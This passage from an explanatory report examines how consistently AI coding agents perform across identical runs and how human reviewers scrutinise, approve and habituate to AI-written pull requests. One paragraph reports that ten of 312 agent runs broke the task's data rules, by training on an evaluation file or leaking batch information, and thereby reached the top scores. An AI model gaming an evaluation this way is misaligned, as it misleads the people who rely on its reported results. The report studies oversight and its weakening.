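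*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a developer's daily work, most of them taken from interviews in which programmers described what they had just done. Another model played the user. Sixteen scenarios, each with a neutral user and a rude one, gave 32 test points. GLM-5.1 passed 15 of them in all five runs and failed one every time. Its results on the other 16 changed from run to run. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to be inconsistent enough to expose variation, so the share of test points with varying results, half in this case, is probably high for agents in general.

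Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also inconsistent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026). The model completed five runs on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Much of the work isn't programming. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. Grading didn't cause the variation, because the researchers graded the same saved outputs five times and got the same verdicts each time.

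Five runs are too few to measure inconsistency precisely. Sonnet's result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of those 87 tasks. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, with the same settings, it varied on 23 (46.0%). Sediqin and colleagues had expected about 13 based on the earlier rate. They published both figures but don't explain the difference.

Newer models' results still vary between runs. Sediqin and colleagues also analysed public runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks with tests that check the final state of the system. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of the tasks passed in some of the five runs and failed in others. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 34 tasks in every run, failed 14 in every run and had mixed results on 18. For Claude Fable 5.1, the counts were 22, 16 and 28.

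Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had fairly similar results on their first runs, with 47 and 43 passes respectively. But 21 of Fable's 43 passes became failures in at least one other run, compared with 13 of Opus's 47. The models came from different leaderboard submissions with their own harnesses and settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Upgrading the model also doesn't reliably make an agent more consistent. Opus 5.5's results varied on 27% of Terminal-Bench tasks, down from 36% for Opus 5, but on 38% of the professional tasks, up from 22%. With so few tasks, chance could explain either change.

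### Why identical attempts diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

In practice, setting a model's temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical output from run to run. The hardware and the way servers group and divide their calculations cause tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the difference can grow. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the 5th token at the model's normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. The lower temperature delayed the divergence but didn't make success rates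 more consistent.

In one case, the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages in Paginator, the part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to the right file but put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. CI would have caught the broken syntax before Tom saw it, but a similar split could just as easily lead to a plausible wrong answer.

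Some apparent inconsistency comes from the machine the agent runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. If an agent runs on a busy server one day and a quiet one the next, a reviewer could mistake the difference in its work for unreliability in the agent itself.

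### A stable average can hide unstable changes

An agent's overall success rate can stay nearly the same from run to run while the tasks it solves change considerably. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, ran six times with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection of issues. Its success rate stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once over the six runs. A team that looks only at the overall success rate may therefore conclude that an agent is more consistent than it is.

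Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report similarly steady totals for more recent agents in *SWE-NFI*. They had eight agent configurations attempt 188 tasks five times each. The tasks involved improving code without changing what it does, such as by adding documentation or handling errors better. The share of valid outputs that preserved the required properties of the original code ranged from 67.1% to 71.9% for Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and from 62.7% to 68.6% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among the outputs that passed these checks, the average improvement score varied even less. It was 13.0 for Claude Code, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 12.7 for Codex, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

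These totals don't show whether the same tasks succeeded each time. Even the erratic agent from the opening example, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, would have a success rate with a standard deviation of only √(0.16/188), or 2.9 percentage points, over 188 tasks, because good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others. A manager can therefore predict quite well how many of next month's changes will fail, but Tom still can't tell whether the change he is reviewing will be one of them.

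An agent's work can also be consistently poor. The steadiest configuration Xue and colleagues tested, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, passed the preservation checks at the same rate, 4.8%, in all five runs, and none of the passing outputs improved the code by their measure.

### How much could a reviewer know in advance?

The published results allow a rough split of the variance. For a task that succeeds with probability *p*, the variance between runs is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds. It can be estimated just by counting how often two runs of the same task disagree.

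GLM-5.1 attempted each of 32 test points five times, which gives 320 pairs of runs on the same test point. In 82 of those pairs, or 25.6%, one run passed and the other failed. Half of that rate, 0.128, is the average variance between runs. The overall pass rate was 72.5%, so the total variance is 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.199. Differences between runs therefore account for about 64% of the total variance, and differences between test points account for the other 36%.

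When a study reports only how many tasks changed result, the same reasoning gives a range. A task with one success or one failure in five runs has four disagreeing pairs of runs out of ten, and a task with two or three successes has six. For SWE-agent, the variance between runs is the rise from pass@1 to pass@2, which was 5.95 percentage points. Sediqin and colleagues calculated the split for Sonnet 4.6 themselves, using scores that include partial credit, and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs.

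| Source | Model | Tasks | Runs per task | Tasks that change result in five runs | Share of variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-agent* | GPT-4 | 300 | 6 | not reported | 40% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 10 | 37% | 33–50% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 500 | 10 | 27% | 23–35% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 50% | 64% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 5 | 25% | 22% |
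| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 5 | 27% | about 24–38% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 | 42% | about 34–53% |

The benchmarks differ too much to rank the models from the table. But in most rows, more than half of the variance is between tasks, so these agents are more like the consistent agent than the erratic one. Between a fifth and two thirds of the variance would remain even if Tom knew exactly how likely the agent was to succeed at each task.

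Tom doesn't know that, because he has only one attempt at a task that nobody has tried before. The researchers identified the unstable tasks by repeating them. None of these studies tested whether a developer could predict from a task description which tasks an agent would solve reliably, but the Matplotlib fix suggests that human intuition about difficulty would be a poor guide.

Some of the instability might be easier to anticipate than it looks from the percentages, because it is concentrated in a minority of tasks. For Sonnet 4.6, the median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the unstable tasks averaged 0.350. A team that could recognise the stable kinds of task could expect little variation between runs on them.

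One successful run is weaker evidence than it looks when an agent's results on a task vary between runs. In the GLM-5.1 results, another run at the same test point passed 82% of the time if one run had passed, and 47% of the time if one had failed. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 averaged only about 2.7 passes in five runs on the tasks it passed the first time but not every time. Tom also mostly sees the runs that went well, because operators have little reason to submit the others.

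### The same job 52 times

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured agents' work with a score, which is finer than whether code passes a test. They gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to make it more accurate. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148. They paired each of three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for a total of 312 runs.

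The agents were dependable in that every run that followed the rules improved the program, but the size of the improvement was largely luck. The average scores of the six agent-model pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the typical standard deviation within a pairing, 0.0107. By the variance formula, knowing which agent and model did the work removes only about 9% of the variance in the score, similar to the 7% removed when Tom knew whether Ruth or Owen wrote a change.

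A team that tries each agent only a few times could therefore easily choose the wrong one. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect differences like those they saw.

In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on data, either by training the program on a file reserved for evaluation or by letting each prediction depend on the other flights in the same batch. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Tom would therefore be more likely to receive one of them if an operator ran an agent several times and submitted the highest-scoring attempt than if the operator ran it once. When the researchers rejected such runs first, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081,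 nearly as much as the whole spread between the pairings. This suggests that repeated attempts help if somebody checks more than the score. These results come from a single machine-learning task, and other kinds of work may vary more or less.

### Tests, routine work and people

Most of these studies count a run as a success if its code passes automated tests. Maintainers reject some patches that pass, so two runs with the same result could produce code that differs a great deal in readability or fit with the project, and the measured variation doesn't include those differences.

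It also leaves out much of what varies in a real project. The researchers held the model, harness and instructions fixed within each set of runs, whereas Tom's queue mixes Ruth's careful set-up with Owen's hasty one. On the other hand, benchmark designers tend to choose difficult tasks, and an agent's results vary less on tasks where it almost always succeeds. Opus 5 reached 99.4% on Dan and colleagues' repaired tasks. At that rate the total variance is at most 0.006, compared with 0.16 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. On routine work where success is that likely, an agent may well be more consistent than anyone on Tom's team.

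None of these studies had people repeat the same tasks, so they don't show that agents vary more than people do. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, because Ruth would remember her first attempt at the discount bug. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers each wrote their program once, which shows how people differ from one another but not how much one person varies. Ruth might also have put the fix somewhere else if she had opened a different file first.

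## Do reviewers hold AI-written changes to a different standard?

Suppose Tom is reviewing two fixes for expired discount codes, one by Ruth and one by an AI agent. Both pass the automated checks and come with tests and a clear description. If he approves Ruth's after five minutes but spends half an hour on the agent's, he is holding them to different standards. Researchers know more about whether reviewers do this than about whether they should.

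*Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They answered matched questions about pull requests written by human developers and pull requests mostly generated by an AI system. Most had experience with both kinds; 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and 49.4% had reviewed more than 40. The researchers recruited participants by e-mailing developers found through GitHub projects and advertising on LinkedIn. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages may not represent developers in general.

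### Lower trust on different grounds

Before reading a change closely, 52.7% of respondents had high or very high trust in human-written code, but only 15.5% had as much in AI-written code. 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. The median drop was one step on the scale, both for people who had reviewed few AI-written changes and for those who had reviewed many.

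Respondents also based their trust on different things. For a human-written change, 77.9% considered the author's track record and 72.5% the author's familiarity with that part of the system, which are the main parts of Ruth's reliability profile. For an AI-written change, 57.5% considered the operator's expertise, and only 32.3% the reputation of the AI tool. Giving more weight to the operator seems sensible, because an agent's work depends on its set-up, but Tom rarely has a record of how well a colleague runs an agent. The share who considered familiarity with the system fell to 44.1%, though part of the drop may be because the question now asked about the operator's familiarity instead of the author's. The share who considered the size of the change, which was worded the same way in both versions, rose from 45.0% to 57.7%.

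The differences continued up to the point of approval.

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often suffices for approval** | | |
| Own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What they do if a doubt remains** | | |
| Block the change until somebody resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
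| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The drop for explanations could be due to chance, but the other differences in the table are too large for that. Forty-four people relied on tests for human-written changes and on their own reasoning for AI-written ones, while six did the reverse. The question about doubt described a part of the change that is probably right but that the reviewer can't check in time. If Tom were unsure how Ruth's fix handles midnight, he would most likely ask her for a test. He would block the agent's fix over the same doubt if he answered like the largest group of respondents.

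When the researchers asked directly, 61.1% said they needed more evidence for AI-written changes, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less.

These answers can't isolate the effect of AI authorship. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page as the question about AI-written ones, and the introduction announced the comparison. This setup could have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the difference. Respondents may also have pictured very different changes for the two questions. Someone who compares a trusted colleague's bug fix with a stranger's large AI-written rewrite has reasons besides AI authorship to trust the rewrite less.

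### More checking and less conversation

Respondents named an average of 2.90 ways of verifying difficult logic in AI-written changes, compared with 3.03 for human-written changes, but the mix of methods differed. For AI-written changes, more respondents ran or inspected the tests (65.0% vs. 52.1%) or rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5% vs. 11.1%), while fewer asked for clarification (50.0% vs. 70.9%).

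Respondents also ranked eight review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). For AI-written changes, running the code locally moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91. Understanding the intent from the description moved down from 2.98 to 4.01, and writing feedback from 5.25 to 6.06. Reasoning about difficult logic stayed at 3.18. These ranks don't measure actual time spent, so they don't show whether AI-written changes take longer to review overall.

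If reviewers work this way, teams may lose some of the other benefits of review. Ruth learns about the pricing code from Tom's comments, and he learns from her answers. An agent may not retain his comments in the next session, so he has less reason to write them.

The reviewer's own reasoning became the main ground for approval, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in respondents who said they worked through difficult logic in their heads (from 56.4% to 46.2%). They may instead reason with the help of running code. They may also say they thought a change through partly because they like to believe they did.

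Respondents' technical reasons for stopping a review were nearly the same for human-written and AI-written changes. Missing or weak tests would stop 47.7% of them for the former and 46.9% for the latter. But twice as many would stop an AI-written change because it was unclear who owned it (29.3%, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes). The share who wanted a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the code was also about twice as high for AI-written changes, at 33.9% compared with 16.3%. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner differed little, at 12.6% for AI-written changes and 13.8% for human-written ones. Naming an owner evidently doesn't satisfy reviewers if that person can't explain the code.

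### Why generated tests and explanations count for less

Respondents inspected tests more often for AI-written changes but accepted those tests less often as grounds for approval. A test can help a reviewer investigate a change without convincing them that it is right.

Suppose an agent takes "valid until 30 June" to mean that a discount code expires when 30 June begins. It writes the function that way, then adds a test that the shop refuses the code at noon on the 30th. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the function. *Plausible Is Not Enough* lists this among the ways a generated test can mislead, along with leaving out the behaviour that matters.

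A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty whoever writes them, and that sound changes always pass their tests. If Ruth's own tests miss 30% of her faulty changes, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90), or 3.2%. If an agent's own tests miss 80% of its faulty changes, a pass lowers it only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90), or 8.2%. Tom would be right to give less weight to the agent's tests, even though its changes are faulty no more often than Ruth's.

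But Ruth can also build her own misunderstanding into a test. The survey shows only that reviewers suspect agents do this more often, not that they do. A test that somebody else wrote before the change, such as one for the last minute of a summer sale, doesn't have this weakness and should count equally for Ruth's changes and an agent's.

Explanations lose value for a related reason. When Tom asked Ruth about midnight, she went back to the code and found a fault. An operator who doesn't understand the change might pass his question to the agent and paste in the reply, which gives Tom another piece of generated text to check. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one respondent wrote. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that coding agents use.)

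The 158 respondents who said that AI-written changes were harder to approve mentioned missing knowledge of the project (40.5%) and code that looks right but isn't (29.1%) more often than weak tests and explanations (15.8%).

### When only the label changes

Experiments can isolate the effect of authorship by showing people comparable code under different labels. These experiments have produced much less clear-cut results than the survey.

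In 2020, Huang and colleagues used a brain scanner and eye tracking to study 37 students as they reviewed pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted machine-labelled pull requests less often, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes the difference as small. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), some admitted that they were biased against computer-generated code but justified it by calling the code too complex and harder to understand. People had written the code labelled as machine-made. The study predates today's coding agents and presented the machine as an automated repair tool, so the result may say little about attitudes to them.

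Singh and colleagues tested AI labels with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Each participant reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it with either a human or an AI label. The researchers also varied the complexity of the code and took account of whether the revision was correct. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on these decisions, but participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

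The result suggests that Tom should worry about tangled changes whoever wrote them, since reviewers are more likely to let mistakes through in those. It doesn't prove that labels never matter, and accepting a suggested revision is a smaller commitment than merging a whole pull request.

Butler and colleagues found no penalty for AI use either, in the same experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers that showed a penalty for junior authors. A short commit message stated whether the author had used AI. The estimated effect of AI use on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 on the standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). This interval rules out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent.

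Familiarity with AI might explain the difference. At the Chinese company, 41% had adopted the AI tools, and the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code themselves. But familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the survey found only a weak sign that respondents trusted AI-written changes more as they reviewed more of them.

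Accountability is another possible explanation. The Microsoft label named a person as the author and AI as that person's tool, so a reviewer still knew whom to ask. The survey covered changes generated mostly by AI, and unclear ownership was one of the respondents' main worries. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The researchers also didn't check whether each Microsoft engineer had noticed the label, so some may have overlooked it.

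### Longer reading isn't always closer reading

Labelling code as AI-written may change how people read it, even if it doesn't change their decision. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 student participants that a language model had generated the code. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, knowing this increased some kinds of checking and improved some of the results. But the students were repairing code and didn't have to decide whether to approve it.

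Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a setup closer to ordinary review. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. All the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. The researchers planted faults in the code, labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

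Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially where it was complex. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. Viewing times hardly differed for very short, simple passages.

But they didn't read more closely, as far as the eye tracker could show. Eyes move across text in jumps. Short jumps suggest detailed reading and long ones suggest skimming, and their length was practically the same with and without the label. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but they had mainly spent more time on it. Twenty of the 32 said the label hadn't changed their approach, but even they tended to glance at the labelled passages or the prompt.

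The experiment can't show whether the extra seconds were useful, because Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many of the planted faults each participant found. They also left tests out of the experiment, though the survey's respondents said they inspect tests more often for AI-written changes. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues, which they cite, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the patch was labeled as machine-written.

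If people misjudge their own reading minutes after doing it, their questionnaire answers about their usual habits are also uncertain. The 43.9% who say they would block a doubtful AI-written change are describing a standard they may not keep to when they have many other pull requests to review. Records of real projects don't easily settle the matter either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies disagree even on whether maintainers accept agents' pull requests more or less often than people's.

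### Calibration or prejudice

Lower trust in AI-written changes is good calibration if those changes are less reliable, and prejudice if reviewers would hold it regardless of the evidence. The survey measured trust but not code quality, so its results can't distinguish the two.

An experiment with identical code can't fully do so either. Suppose that 10% of human-written changes in the shop and 20% of AI-written ones are faulty, and that a close reading catches 60% of faults. Tom reads one of each and finds nothing wrong. The chance that a fault remains is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or 4.3%, for the human-written change and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80), or 9.1%, for the AI-written one. He should worry more about the AI-written change even if the two look equally good to him. To bring its risk down to 4.3%, his reading would have to catch 82% of faults. On these figures, ignoring the label would be a mistake.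 But if the true fault rate were 10% for both, the extra reading would take time away from changes that need it more.

The most useful evidence would therefore be fault rates for comparable AI-written and human-written changes from the same project. Reviewers would have to read both equally closely, or they could find more faults in the agent's changes just by looking harder, which would seem to confirm their suspicion. Suppose 10% of the changes from both Ruth and the agent are faulty, but Tom catches 60% of the faults in the agent's changes and only 20% of those in Ruth's. He will find faults in 6% of the agent's changes and 2% of hers, and conclude that the agent is three times as bad. Ruth's good record had the reverse problem, looking better than it should because Tom read her work lightly.

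Experiments could also show whether suspicion improves decisions. Singh and colleagues separately counted how often people accepted incorrect revisions and rejected correct ones. If an AI label led reviewers to reject more faulty changes but no more sound ones, their caution would be useful. If it led them to reject more sound changes but no more faulty ones, their caution would only do harm. If they rejected more of both, its value would depend on whether a missed defect does more harm than a delay. Rejecting sound work is also unfair to the person who submitted it.

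A well-calibrated reviewer should also become less suspicious when the evidence is good. *Plausible Is Not Enough* proposes experiments that compare an AI label alone with a label plus project-specific evidence, measuring how many defects reviewers find and how long they take. Tom's doubt would be hard to justify if it stayed just as strong after he saw that someone had independently tested the risky dates.

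The survey contains some signs that reviewers aren't simply hostile to AI. Half of the respondents had the same main reason for approving AI-written and human-written changes, and their technical reasons for stopping a review were similar. One participant in the eye-tracking experiment, a game developer, would assume that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for the effort, but the same code in an AI-written function would just look strange. That may be a fair inference if agents often add needless complexity, but it also means that an agent's unusual solution gets less benefit of the doubt when it is correct.

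Even an accurate average fault rate would be a crude guide to a particular change. If Tom expected the same fault rate from everything labelled "AI-written", he would be too hard on the changes Ruth makes with her careful set-up and too easy on Owen's.

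## How much scrutiny do AI-written pull requests get, and how well do they hold up?

Reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a stricter standard. Project records show what actually happened to a change, including who commented on it, who approved it and whether anyone later reverted it. These records are better evidence of how much attention a change received than of the code's quality.

### Fewer changes go in unread

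*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes a study of 2,860 GitHub projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests in 2025. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%.

A minority of projects caused most of the early gap. In every month, the median project merged almost no changes without review, whether people or agents wrote them. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written changes merged all of them unreviewed, and by February 2026, 13% did.

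Maintainers also seem to choose which changes to merge without review. Projects that merge some work without review did so for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactorings (which restructure code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change. Skipping review of tests may create more work than it saves. If Tom merges an agent's test that wrongly expects the shop to refuse a discount code at noon on its last day, CI will pass every later change that makes the same mistake.

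*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports much less review. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% had been reviewed only by other agents, and 15.9% had a person involved in the review. The count includes pull requests that were never merged, and reviewers have little reason to read a change that its operator has abandoned.

### The operator as author or reviewer

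A review is worth more when it comes from someone other than the author, but it isn't obvious who the author of an agent's change is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* groups merged changes by who took part in the discussion and averages the results so that every project counts equally over the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
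| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool and the operator is the author, only the last two rows count as independent review, which covers 25.4% of agent-written changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the operator is an independent reviewer, so the 40.1% also counts. That brings independent review of agent-written changes to 65.5%, well above the human rate.

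Neither way of counting is quite right for Tom. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to fix the discount codes and reads its diff before anyone else does. Because she didn't write the code, she may notice a slip that she would overlook in her own. But if she wrongly told the agent that codes expire at the start of their last day, she will judge the code by the same mistake. Her reading checks how the agent carried out her instructions, but it hardly checks the instructions themselves. Tom also learns nothing from it about how the pricing code has changed.

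### When changes outgrow the reviewers

Reviewers at private companies, which public GitHub data don't cover, may be under more pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work.

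The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%. Throughout the period, they approved roughly half of all changes without comment.

These percentages don't show how much work reviewers took on. Before the surge, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review and 39 drew a written comment. In the time it once took to produce those 100 changes, the company later produced about 310, of which roughly 99 had no human review and 65 drew a comment. Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout,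 while roughly doubling the number of silent approvals. A reviewer might also approve silently after a close reading that found nothing, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed.

AI-written pull requests seem to get less review partly because of who submits them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. When the researchers weighted the results by contributor, the gap disappeared, which suggests that prolific contributors cause most of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who run many agents, was about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, and later fell below 30%. These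 developers already had less of their work reviewed than their colleagues did, and agents gave them far more to submit.

### Approving more and commenting less

People who review agents' changes may get less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. These rates are low because many reviews leave comments without a verdict. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments on lines of code fell by 22%.

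Psychologists would expect something like this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without sufficiently weighing other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can come from complacency, when people check a system less because it has usually been right. Attention also fades during long spells of monitoring. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces this effect to work by Mackworth. If Tom has approved thirty sound changes from an agent, he may look at the green mark and the tidy description on the next one and not ask about midnight.

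Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, and Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. General leniency doesn't explain the rise, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes also didn't get smaller. The reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

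That last pattern doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully. Reviewers comment mainly when they want something changed, so better code from the agents would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents did receive updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, two of the same researchers reanalyzed the same data and found that the comments, though fewer, were about as long, varied and specific as before.

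Reading less can also be good calibration. By the formula Tom used for his colleagues, thirty sound changes lower an unknown author's estimated fault rate from 10% to 1/40, or 2.5%, far below the 11.1% at which close reading becomes worth the time. This holds only if he read those thirty closely enough to know they were sound. Counts of approvals and comments can't show whether Tom is calibrated or approving out of habit, but his response to changed evidence would. A calibrated reviewer would slow down after the operator switched models or when the agent first touched the payment code.

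Yu and colleagues find oversight weakening, while the study that reports a fall in unreviewed merges finds it recovering. These findings can both be true, because more changes can get a human reviewer while each experienced reviewer says less about them. The two datasets also overlap for only about three months in 2025.

Longer discussions aren't a clear sign of closer reading either. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that conversations about a particular piece of code had 11.8% more comments when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's (about 1.97 versus 1.76), but the count includes the agent's own replies. In one exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. Instructions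 like this are common, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* classifies 28.4% of human comments on agent-written changes as steering the agent.

Clarifying questions also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%), according to Zhong and colleagues. This fits the survey, in which fewer respondents said they would ask for clarification when a change was AI-written. The number of comments therefore depends not only on scrutiny but also on instructions, misunderstandings and whether reviewers think a question is worth asking.

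### Acceptance and what it leaves out

The first figures on acceptance come from the spring of 2025, when Claude Code was new. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent-written ones and 58.5% of the human-written ones were accepted without revision.

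Matching the developers removes some of the difference between careful and careless operators, but the figures don't show that agents' code was faulty more often. Most rejections were for reasons to do with the project, such as somebody having chosen another solution or the change being too large. Among the changes that the researchers classified by hand, 39.9% of agent-written ones had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human-written ones. A maintainer who wants the bug fix but not the refactoring that came with it may reject both.

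Newer figures are less clear. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell from 91% to 85% as AI-written changes grew from almost none to about 90% of the total. But when the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written ones merged as often as the rest. Many of the open-source studies that disagree about acceptance use the same dataset, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* attributes the disagreement to the agents, projects and thresholds each study chose.

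Even with better agreement, the merge rate wouldn't measure quality, because it depends on the reviewer as well as the code. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, and a reviewer merges everything except the faults he catches. If he catches 60% of them, he merges 88 changes out of 100, and 8 of those (9.1%) are faulty. If he gets tired and catches only 20%, he merges 96, and 16 of those (16.7%) are faulty. The merge rate rises by 8 percentage points, but the merged code is worse. Operators also affect the rate by choosing which attempts to submit.

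### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

Hiding who or what wrote a patch can help reviewers judge the code separately from its reputation. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three Python projects review fixes for issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified without knowing which were AI-written. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before.

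Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though a maintainer had previously approved every one, so the verdicts depend partly on who is reviewing and when. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect and divided raw rates by it, so that 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

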